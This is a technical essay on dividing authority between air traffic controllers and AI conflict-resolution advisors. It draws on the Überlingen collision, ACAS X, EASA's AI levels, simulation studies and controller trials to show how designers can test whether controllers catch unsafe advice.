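Two aircraft, A and B, are cruising at flight level 340 at 450 knots. B is approaching from A's right, their paths cross at right angles, and both are four minutes from the crossing point. The controller must keep them 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart and plans to have A descend 1,000 feet. A tool trained on records of past conflicts recommends that A turn right by 15 degrees and pass behind B.

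Both plans work, but they have different deadlines. At 1,000 feet per minute, the descent takes a minute, and A must complete it before the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other, which happens about 28 seconds before they would meet. The controller can wait about two and a half minutes before instructing A to descend. The turn must begin within 23 seconds, because after that a 15-degree turn is no longer enough.

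The next table gives the closest distance for several versions of the turn, assuming level flight, no wind and instant changes of heading.

| What the aircraft do | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| A turns right by 15° at once | 5.5 NM |
| A turns left by 15° at once | 5.5 NM |
| A turns right by 15° one minute late | 4.2 NM |
| A turns right by 15°, and a minute later changes to 15° left of its original heading | 2.5 NM |
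| A and B both turn right by 7° at once | 5.2 NM |
| Only one of them turns right by 7° | 2.6 NM |

Four situations then need examining:

| Situation | Unsafe control action | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The controller gives the turn too late | Comparing the two plans takes longer than 23 seconds |
| Late change of advice | The controller turns A right and then left | The two turns are equally good, so a small change in the radar data reverses the recommendation |
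| Half-executed plan | Only one of two aircraft turns | The frequency is busy, or the second crew misses the call |
| Simultaneous RA | The controller passes on new advice to a crew that is flying an RA | Neither the tool nor the controller has received the RA |

In the first situation, the controller can still order the descent he had planned after the advised turn has expired, so he loses nothing by rejecting the turn. It is dangerous for him to think about the turn for half a minute and then accept it, because advice that was good when given may no longer be safe.

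A late change is more dangerous because every piece of advice can be correct when it appears. A can avoid B by turning either right or left, but turning one way and then the other takes it back towards B. The Tupolev's "climb" RA depended on a similarly small difference, about 50 feet of altitude. Any method that picks the best option can switch between options that are nearly equal. With a trained model, designers may not know where these switches occur until they test for them.

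A plan can be half executed when the tool splits a manoeuvre between two aircraft to disturb each of them less. If one crew doesn't receive its part, the aircraft pass at half the planned distance. Poh describes a similar scenario, in which a communications error delivers new trajectories to only some aircraft, and those aircraft do not check them. In another, the ground system issues a partial solution as a planned first step, but its workload then prevents it from resolving the remaining conflicts.

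Combining the controller's plan with the tool's can also be unsafe. The controller has checked that flight level 330 is free along A's present track, and the tool has checked flight level 340 along the new track. If A both turns and descends, it enters airspace neither has checked.

An RA would come about 35 seconds before the aircraft met, when they were roughly 6 miles apart. A 15-degree turn at that point would separate them by less than a mile, so the tool could no longer help much. Its advice may also be least reliable then, because RAs are rare and training data from ordinary conflicts will include few aircraft that suddenly leave their clearances. If the tool does not receive the RA, it will calculate its next recommendation as if both crews were still following the controller's instructions.

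### Turn the unsafe actions into constraints

The first constraint on authority is that one identified person or system decides which plan the crews receive. This is simple if only the controller sees the advice, because the controller decides and the tool transmits nothing. The display must also make clear that the advice is not an order. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used STPA-Coordination to study pairs of trainees operating up to three drones. The trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a suggestion from a peer, particularly while swapping roles, which delayed their tasks. The study covers a single training programme, but the same problem could easily arise on a controller's screen.

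The decision is harder to assign when a tool can address crews directly. Poh derives two requirements: somebody must explicitly decide who is resolving a conflict, and if there are several solutions, somebody must decide which one the aircraft will fly. For TCAS, the RA rule meets the second requirement. According to Poh, nothing in today's system meets the first, so a controller can still start to resolve a conflict that TCAS has taken over.

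Poh then finds that giving that decision to either the ground or the aircraft delays the other. If the ground decides, an aircraft that detects an urgent conflict must report it and wait for permission to act, and if the aircraft decide, the ground must wait to be asked. At Überlingen, the RAs came only seven seconds after the controller began the first instruction, which left no time for such an exchange. A fixed rule agreed in advance is therefore better for urgent conflicts than a decision made at the time, while Poh's procedure suits conflicts that are still minutes away.

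Timing needs three constraints:

- Each recommendation shows the time by which the crew must begin the manoeuvre, and disappears when that time has passed.
- Once the controller has begun to give an instruction, the tool does not replace the advice behind it with a different solution that is merely as good or slightly better.
- If the instruction will no longer keep the aircraft apart, the tool warns the controller and shows what has changed.

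The last constraint is necessary because the second creates a new hazard. A tool that never changes its advice could keep recommending a turn to the controller after a third aircraft's movement has made that turn dangerous.

Both the controller and the tool need feedback. When the controller decides to send A down, radar shows the descent only after it has begun. Until then, the tool's process model has A staying at flight level 340. The tool therefore needs the controller's instructions as an input, which TCAS II never had. The controller needs to see which parts of a plan the crews have acknowledged and which are still to come.

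During an RA, the tool should withdraw all advice for the aircraft concerned until their crews report clear of conflict. This requires RA downlink or a prompt entry by the controller. Designers have to count a missing or late RA notification as a separate failure, because the tool will appear to be working normally without it.

These constraints also take up the controller's attention. The trainees whom Stensrud and colleagues observed sometimes missed cues because the system produced too many alerts. Expiry times, change warnings and acknowledgements could have the same effect if the tool displayed them for every conflict.

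### Calculate who is wrong in a disagreement

It may seem simpler to give precedence to whichever source is more accurate. Suppose each conflict has two possible solutions, one right and one wrong. The tool chooses wrongly in 1 per cent of conflicts, the controller in 2 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

- only the tool is wrong: 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098
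- only the controller is wrong: 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198
- they disagree: 0.0098 + 0.0198 = 0.0296

The tool is therefore wrong in 0.0098 / 0.0296, or about 33 per cent, of its disagreements with the controller, even though it is right 99 per cent of the time overall. The error rate is higher in disagreements because they exclude the cases in which both are right, which are the great majority.

On these assumptions, always following the tool is still the better fixed rule. In 10,000 conflicts it would produce 100 errors, compared with 200 for always following the controller. The case for the tool weakens or changes once the assumptions do. Here are some invented variations, all with the same overall error rates:

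| Assumption | Only the tool wrong | Only the controller wrong | Both wrong | Tool wrong in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 10,000 conflicts | 98 | 198 | 2 | 33% |
| Shared errors, 10,000 conflicts | 20 | 120 | 80 | 14% |
| Conditions vary: 9,500 routine conflicts | 49 | 179 | 1 | 21% |
| Conditions vary: 500 unusual conflicts | 48 | 18 | 2 | 73% |

If the tool has learned from controllers' own decisions, its errors are unlikely to be independent of theirs. In the row with shared errors, the tool does better when the two disagree, but their agreement is less reassuring because both are wrong in 80 conflicts instead of 2, with no disagreement to alert anyone.

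Error rates also vary with the traffic and the weather. In the last row, the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of unusual conflicts and the controller in 4 per cent. Following the tool in routine conflicts and the controller in unusual ones would produce 70 errors, fewer than either fixed rule. But this works only if the controller can recognise an unusual conflict in time, and knowing the tool's average accuracy doesn't help the controller do that.

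The controller's errors and the tool's may not be equally serious. If the controller's errors usually cause a small loss of separation, while the tool's occasionally send an aircraft towards another, counting them equally is misleading. If the errors are independent, following the controller becomes the better rule once the tool's errors are on average about twice as harmful as the controller's (198 / 98 ≈ 2).

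The assumption of one right answer matters most. Real conflicts usually have several solutions, and in the invented example the turn and the descent were both correct. Both plans at Überlingen were also correct, and a test that scored each source separately would have marked both as right. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller's plan and the other followed TCAS's. Separate accuracy scores don't measure how often that will happen. A precedence rule has to make everyone follow the same plan, even when the rejected plan was just as good.

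### Place ACAS X between written rules and learning

People sometimes cite ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, as proof that aviation has already handed authority to AI. An article that the International Federation of Airworthiness reprinted in May 2026 calls it "AI-augmented" and notes that it overrides controllers in real time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) reports more cautiously that AI has "informed" the system. The laboratory's James Kuchar describes TCAS as safe but rigid and prone to false alerts, because aircraft now fly close together more often than they did when engineers designed it in the 1980s.

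The RA override rule dates from a time when every RA came from hand-written logic, so it has nothing to do with AI. It covers ACAS X because the new system issues the same kind of advisory.

The logic differs in that a computer optimised it, using the engineers' probabilities of how encounters develop. The engineers assigned a penalty to each bad outcome. Working backwards from the closest point of an encounter, the computer found the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a table. In flight, the unit estimates the situation and looks up the advisory.

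To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If alerting now leaves a collision probability of 0.0001, the expected penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If waiting another second raises the probability to 0.0003, the expected penalty of waiting is 3, so the unit alerts. If waiting raises it only to 0.00015, the expected penalty is 1.5, so the unit stays silent. Engineers can change this balance by altering a penalty and rerunning the computation instead of rewriting rules. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) says this should shorten development and make it easier to produce versions for drones and light aircraft.

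Unlike a model trained on controllers' decisions, ACAS X does not infer from examples what a good solution looks like. The closest machine learning method is reinforcement learning, which also looks for behaviour that keeps penalties low but estimates it from repeated trials. Engineers can state the assumptions behind the ACAS X table and inspect any entry. The assumptions can still be wrong, and a table of that size is no easier to read through than a trained model.

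EUROCONTROL tested the airliner version, ACAS Xa, against TCAS II version 7.1 in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) gives these results:

- With pilots who followed their RAs, the safety benefit was 16 to 24 per cent greater.
- When one pilot did not follow the RA, it was about 47 per cent greater.
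- The number of RAs fell by about 60 per cent.
- Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II did slightly better when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.
- ACAS Xa issued RAs in 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS II. The missing RAs were all in encounters where the aircraft closed very slowly.

The improvement with an uncooperative pilot is the most relevant to Überlingen, and the European acceptance criteria include a separate group of "Überlingen-like" encounters. But the standard simulation used a pilot who did not respond, which is a milder problem than a crew following a contrary instruction. The drop in RAs should also help, because it leaves fewer chances for a controller's instruction to conflict with one. However, ACAS Xa issued an RA without at least five seconds' warning from a traffic advisory in 104 simulated encounters, compared with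 71.

None of this gives the controller any more information. EUROCAE (2023), the European body that publishes standards for aviation electronics, describes ACAS X as a last resort that operates independently of air traffic control. The ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, says the cockpit alerts and displays stay the same. A crew with ACAS Xa could still hear "climb" just after a controller told them to descend.

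Europe's mixed fleet also suggests a partial solution to the problem of separate tools. An aircraft with ACAS Xa may meet one with TCAS II, and the two systems can rank manoeuvres differently. They can use different selection methods because they still coordinate, provided both act consistently with the choice they exchange. Suppliers of learned tools for neighbouring sectors could agree on a similar exchange without sharing their models.

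The FAA has approved ACAS X and airliners now carry it, according to the article reprinted by the airworthiness federation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed admitting it to European airspace in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), and Flight International reports that the resulting law took effect on 10 March 2025. Airlines do not have to switch. In the United States, a House bill would require selected civil rotorcraft in the busiest airspace to carry a related version, ACAS Xr, according to the House Transportation Committee's *ANS to HR. 7613 Section by Section* (2026).

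### Read how EASA divides authority

EASA's proposed rules for AI start from the question that ACAS X raises, which is how much a system may decide. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with the effect on safety as a further criterion for how much assurance they need. There are three levels:

| Level | EASA's description | Who decides |
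|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistance to a human | The human |
| 2 | Cooperation or collaboration between human and AI | The AI system can take decisions automatically, under human oversight |
| 3 | Advanced automation | The AI system, with the human at a distance or absent |

EASA set out the first two levels in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, a guidance document for machine learning. A proposed third issue adds Level 3 and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. *EASA AI concept paper*, an independent summary by mefby, describes Level 2 as ranging from a tool that helps a person reach their own goal to a system that shares the goal, with the person still mainly responsible. The machine has full authority only at Level 3.

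The invented tool would be at Level 1 if it only displayed a recommended turn. It would be at Level 2 if it sent the turn to the crew unless the controller stopped it. The controller would then have to assess the advice and intervene within the 23 seconds that the turn allowed, and a formal right to intervene would be of little use if that was too short a time to assess the advice.

How people use a tool can also shift authority to it without changing the tool's level. A controller who accepts every recommendation from a Level 1 tool has in practice given it the decision. EASA warned in a paper for a 2026 ICAO meeting that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

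Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed a general framework for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The framework covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Unmanned Airspace, follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

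Those specific rules will have to cover conflicts between systems, because a level describes only how authority is divided between one system and the person who uses or oversees it. Two tools in neighbouring sectors can both be at Level 1, each with a controller in charge, and still send two aircraft to the same altitude.

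## Test the arrangement in simulation and with controllers

A division of authority that seems sound in the design can still fail when two instructions arrive seconds apart. Before a system enters service, designers can look for such failures by simulating the people and machines together and by watching controllers use the tool on simulated traffic.

### Simulate the people as well as the machines

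Clancey, Linde and colleagues (2013) modelled the Überlingen collision for NASA in *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations*. They used Brahms, a simulation language that represents how people actually work, including where they depart from written procedures.

Each simulated person has beliefs, which can be false or out of date, and a set of activities. Each activity has a duration and a priority, and starts when the person's beliefs meet its conditions. In one version, the Zurich controller's priorities were 100 for resolving a conflict he had noticed, 60 for answering a crew that had just entered the sector, 40 for handling a landing aircraft and 5 for watching the radar. Handling the late Airbus could therefore keep him from watching the radar and noticing the conflict, even though resolving it would have been his most urgent task.

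The researchers could switch six conditions on or off: the second controller, TCAS, the Tupolev crew's willingness to follow it, the full radar display with its STCA, the Airbus and the telephones. This gives 64 combinations, but only 48 are meaningful because the crew cannot follow TCAS when it is off. The researchers ran ten of these, plus one case with no controller and no TCAS. The table shows the most informative results.

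| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No controller and no TCAS | Collision |
| Two controllers, degraded radar, no telephones | No collision; the controller acts before TCAS |
| One controller, full radar, no telephones | No collision; the STCA warns him |
| As on the night, but the Tupolev's crew follow TCAS | No collision |
| As on the night, but without TCAS | Collision; the controller acts too late |
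| As on the night | Depends on the timing |

The second row supports the view that a second controller could have made up for the failed equipment. The fifth row seems to contradict Ladkin, who argued that the aircraft would have missed each other without an RA. But Ladkin used the actual time of the controller's instruction, while the simulated controller spoke later.

Clancey and colleagues then ran the accident configuration 100 times, letting the program vary how long each activity took. The aircraft collided in 19 runs. This is not an estimate of how likely the accident was, because in some runs the aircraft reached the crossing point at different times, and a comparison with the BFU's data exposed errors in the model. Telephone and radio calls lasted 2 to 4 seconds instead of 20 to 30, traffic advisories came about 15 seconds early, and the simulated controller noticed some conflicts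 too readily and others hardly at all.

After correcting these errors, the researchers examined ten runs in which the aircraft were on a collision course. They counted a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a collision, and found two. Grouping the runs by the time of the controller's instruction shows why:

| Controller begins the instruction | Runs | RA for the Boeing | Vertical gap when the paths cross |
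|---|---|---|---|
| 42 to 70 seconds before the RA | 3 | Climb | No collision |
| 13 seconds before | 1 | Descend | More than 200 ft |
| 8 seconds before | 2 | Descend | Less than 50 ft: collision |
| 4 or 6 seconds before | 2 | Descend | Just over 100 ft |
| 12 or 16 seconds after | 2 | Descend | More than 600 ft |

At Überlingen the interval was seven seconds. In the three earliest cases, the Tupolev was already 270 to 534 feet lower when the RA came, so TCAS measured the descent and chose a manoeuvre that fitted it. A controller who acts early enough therefore gives TCAS the missing information through the aircraft's movement. In the two latest cases, the Boeing started descending first, while the Tupolev was still level. The danger was greatest when the controller's instruction came too late for TCAS to detect its effect, but early enough for both aircraft to start descending together.

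These effects of timing are more reliable than the number of collisions. For convenience, the programmers had the model's TCAS create a visible sign of the impending collision once it had issued a traffic advisory, and the simulated controller noticed this sign when he read the radar. The real controller received nothing from TCAS, so the model may exaggerate how often a controller acts between the traffic advisory and the RA. The researchers also gave both aircraft the descent rates recorded at Überlingen, so a collision was certain whenever the two descents began at the same relative times.

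### Search the possible timings

Ten or even 100 random runs can miss a dangerous sequence. In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues searched the same model with a model checker, a program that works through the possible paths one by one. They asked when the Airbus's arrival could lead to a collision, and whether arriving in that period always led to one.

A single path took about 15 minutes to compute, so a complete search would have taken weeks. The researchers therefore tried only the shortest, middle and longest duration of each activity. The number of paths still grows quickly as activities are added. Six activities would give 3⁶ = 729 paths, which would take more than a week to compute.

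About a third of the paths ended in a collision. In the ten random runs, the controller always finished with the Airbus after the RA, but in the real event he had finished before the traffic advisory. The model checker found paths with the real order, and the aircraft collided in some of them but not in others. The Airbus could make the controller's task harder, but its timing alone did not determine whether the aircraft collided.

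The share of paths that end in a collision can differ from the probability of a collision. Suppose a telephone call can last 2, 20 or 200 seconds and only the longest leads to a collision. One path in three then ends in a collision, but if only one call in 50 lasts that long, the probability is 2 per cent. The method can include such probabilities, for example by giving a simulated pilot a 70 per cent chance of reaching a particular belief. Rungta and colleagues did not use this feature for Überlingen, where every belief changed with certainty. They left probable human errors for later work.

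Neither study included a learned advisory system, but designers could connect one to the simulation in place of TCAS. They could then vary how long a controller takes to compare two plans, when the system changes its advice and when a crew hears it. The search would find dangerous sequences only among the behaviours they included. They would need trials with people to learn how controllers respond to advice they disagree with.

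### Show controllers their own solutions

The basic difficulty in such trials is telling whether a controller rejects advice because it is bad, because it differs from their own plan or because it comes from a machine. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how a European project called MUFASA ran a trial without building a tool. The researchers recorded how 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland resolved a set of conflicts, and later played the solutions back to them as a machine's advice.

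Half the recommendations were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but safe solutions to the same conflicts. To keep controllers from recognising the traffic, the researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points. The controllers could accept each recommendation or reject it and do something else.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn reported in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) that controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and answered it faster when it matched their own solutions. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8 per cent), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. They would therefore have rejected about a quarter of the advice from a system that perfectly copied their past decisions.

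The setting differed greatly from ordinary work. The scenarios lasted two minutes and ran at four times normal speed, all aircraft flew at one level, and controllers could change only headings and speeds. The controllers averaged two and a half years' experience.

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn presented a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, which looked for reasons why controllers would reject their own solutions. Fourteen Swedish controllers each resolved the same conflict four times without help. Ten were consistent by at least one of the researchers' four definitions, such as always turning an aircraft behind the other one. They were much less consistent in the details, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay can therefore match a controller's general approach and still differ from what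 the controller would do today.

Nine of the 14 were trainees, who then received advice on the same conflict. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their own solution (77.8 per cent) and 12 of 18 that differed from it (66.7 per cent). A difference of two acceptances could easily be due to chance. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) reports on the same trainees, so it does not add an independent result.

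The other five were experienced controllers, and the researchers told them the advice came either from a colleague or from a machine. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations whatever the source. In questionnaires they slightly favoured the human adviser, and some said they had accepted advice they did not agree with.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had told participants that every recommendation would resolve the conflict, so it was reasonable to accept one that was not their favourite. But neither this experiment nor the Shannon trial, where all the advice was workable, can show what controllers would do with unsafe advice.

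### Try advice from a trained model

MAHALO, a later European project, replaced the replays with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyse the results of 32. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

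The recommendations came from three kinds of model:

- A personal model imitated the individual controller.
- A group model was a neural network trained on the decisions of many controllers.
- An optimised model ignored controllers' preferences. It used reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible.

The researchers derived the personal models from patterns in each controller's solutions because no controller had supplied enough examples to train a network, so these models were not really learned.

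Controllers' preferences varied by scenario. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice. In one Swedish scenario, they preferred personal and group advice to optimised advice, and in the other they preferred personal and optimised advice to group advice. The optimised advice came early in Italy, with a target of about 7 nautical miles between passing aircraft, and late in Sweden, with a target of more than 10.

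In the Italian scenario, controllers rated the personalised advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. Because the personalised advice had failed to match them, their dislike of it is poor evidence against personalising. The researchers' conclusion that personalising makes advice more acceptable is also hard to accept without qualification.

The pattern was clearer for passing distance. The researchers split controllers into halves by how close their usual distance was to the optimised advice. In the other Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation on the screen, the typical controller in the closer half left the distance unchanged, while the typical change in the other half was about 2.6 miles.

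MAHALO has no simple acceptance rate to compare with the earlier ones because controllers could accept a heading, adjust it slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could also reject the advice outright. Each controller met the same two conflicts nine times, and the simulation paused for ratings after each response, so the trials provide little evidence about surprise or pressure.

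Training a network on so few examples was difficult with the models of that time, but may not be with current ones. Controllers' habit of judging advice against their own preferred distance is less likely to have changed.

More recent research focuses less on whether controllers accept tools and more on how they judge them. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that controllers in the United Kingdom already work safely with tools that are not fully dependable, because they know where each tool can be relied on and how to work around it elsewhere. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) adds that controllers continually reassess colleagues and institutions as well as tools. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines the testing of AI agents under a regulated assessment framework and cites the British regulator's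 training objectives for new controllers. Meeting such objectives would show that an agent can do a controller's task, but a separate test is needed to show whether a controller notices when the agent is wrong.

### Separate good advice rejected from bad advice accepted

A controller can fail by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice, and an overall acceptance rate hides the difference. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are safe and 10 unsafe. Two invented controllers both accept 90:

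| | Safe advice accepted | Safe advice rejected | Unsafe advice accepted | Unsafe advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Controller B | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Controller A accepts nine in ten recommendations, safe or unsafe, so the review adds almost nothing. Controller B rejects most of the unsafe recommendations but few of the safe ones.

Accepting bad advice can put two aircraft on a collision course, while rejecting good advice usually causes some delay or inefficiency, provided the controller has another safe solution and enough time to use it. Designers who try only to raise acceptance will reduce rejections of good advice but may increase the more dangerous error of accepting bad advice.

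The MUFASA trials and their Swedish follow-up measured only the rejection of good advice. To measure the acceptance of bad advice as well, a tester needs four kinds of recommendation: safe and unsafe advice that matches the controller's usual solution, and safe and unsafe advice that departs from it. Unsafe advice that matches the usual solution is the hardest to arrange and probably the hardest to notice. To arrange it, the tester can take a conflict that the controller always resolves the same way and add a third aircraft that makes this solution dangerous.

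Small trials say little about rare failures. If controllers reject all of 20 unsafe recommendations, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Showing that the acceptance rate for unsafe recommendations is below 1 per cent would take about 300 such recommendations with no acceptances. This number assumes independent cases, but repeated tests of a few people are not independent.

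### Keep an independent check when personalising advice

Personalised advice is easier to accept because the controller has less to compare, but for the same reason it may be less useful as a check. If a controller tends to overlook slow climbing traffic, a tool trained on that controller's decisions may recommend the same turns into that traffic's path. The controller then sees the agreement as confirmation, although both are wrong, as in the earlier calculation with shared errors.

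Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledged in 2015 that advice that matches a controller's own solutions will sometimes reproduce human errors. They suggested a tool that begins by matching the controller and gradually moves towards better solutions as trust grows. This could make the tool easier to introduce, but controllers would come to trust it while its advice rarely challenged them, and then apply that trust to advice of a different kind. A tester would have to repeat the trials after each change.

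Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw guidelines from MAHALO that avoid some of this risk. They advise against a tool that only imitates the controller, and recommend one that looks for the best solution and adjusts it to personal preference where appropriate, such as in the passing distance. Designers could apply this by having the tool check every solution for safety without using the controller's past decisions, then rank the safe ones by preference. A controller who likes wide margins would get them, but past habits would not affect which turns the tool classifies as safe.

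Their recommendation that the tool give its advice before the controller has decided is harder to reconcile with an independent check. It avoids conflict between two finished plans, but a controller who sees the advice first may never work out their own solution. A trial should compare both orders. If controllers catch more unsafe advice when they decide first, designers have to weigh that benefit against the time that deciding first takes.

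### Test whether explanations help

Controllers would presumably make better use of advice if they knew the reasons for it. MAHALO tested three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third also included a short text giving the planned passing distance.

More explanation did not improve the controllers' responses overall, and may have made them worse. Westin and colleagues sensibly argue that a controller who can see the planned distance can compare it with the distance they prefer, and will change the advice if the two are far apart. If the purpose is an informed decision, the explanation succeeded by giving controllers a reason to disagree.

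The nine Swedish trainees also tried two displays. They found the reasons for the advice easier to understand with the richer one, but accepted advice no more or less often. When the advice differed from their own solution, they typically took 13.3 seconds to respond with the richer display and 10.2 seconds with the simpler one, though this difference could be chance. The simulator ran at twice normal speed, so if response times were measured in real time, the simulated aircraft flew on for about 27 and 20 seconds before the trainees responded. In the earlier invented example, the turn had to begin within 23 seconds.

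Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that explanations are most valuable when the controller disagrees with the tool, and that in urgent situations the planned passing distance may be enough explanation. They also write that controllers need no explanation as long as the system "is doing the right thing", but a controller deciding whether to accept advice does not yet know whether it is right.

None of these results shows whether explanations help controllers detect unsafe advice. Explanations could even make it harder to detect. The 2015 study cites earlier research in which well-designed explanations increased trust but could conceal a machine's errors. A fair test would pair safe and unsafe recommendations with equally good explanations and count how many of each the controllers accept.

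### Record what happens in disagreements and under pressure

Ratings of trust and agreement are easy to collect, but the experienced Swedish controllers show that people may accept advice they do not agree with. A tester should therefore record what controllers do and what happens to the aircraft, as well as what they say:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own solution | In some runs, ask for it before showing the advice | Whether the advice really matches, and whether it changes the controller's mind |
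| Acceptance of safe and of unsafe advice | Count them separately | Whether the controller can tell them apart |
| Changes to the advice | Recalculate the separation after each change | A small adjustment that makes a safe plan unsafe |
| Time until the crew starts the manoeuvre | Compare it with the latest safe time | Good advice that the controller accepts too late |
| Instructions that reach each crew | Log the source of each one | A mixture of two plans, or a plan that only one crew receives |
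| The controller's process model | Pause the traffic and ask what each aircraft will do next | A false belief that has not yet caused harm |
| Work without the tool | Repeat the same conflicts after weeks of use | Loss of skill |

Testers should create disagreements deliberately, because ordinary traffic may produce few. In some, both plans should be safe, so that any harm comes from delay or from mixing the two. In others, either the tool's advice or the controller's usual solution should be wrong, but not both. Testers should tell participants that the tool can make mistakes, but not when it will make them. If half the advice is unsafe, participants will check everything, so testers need to scatter the unsafe cases among many ordinary ones.

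Testers should stage the same disagreement with minutes left and with seconds left. In the Brahms runs, a few seconds separated a collision from a miss, so for the runs with seconds left, testers can use a simulation to find the most dangerous interval. They can then test controllers in that interval while another crew calls on the radio. Some runs should include an RA while the tool's advice is still on the screen.

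Even a large trial covers only a short period with a new tool. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* recommends training controllers in the strengths and limits of AI agents, and monitoring the agents continuously in service. Testers could also use the recordings of real disagreements as test cases whenever the supplier retrains the model.
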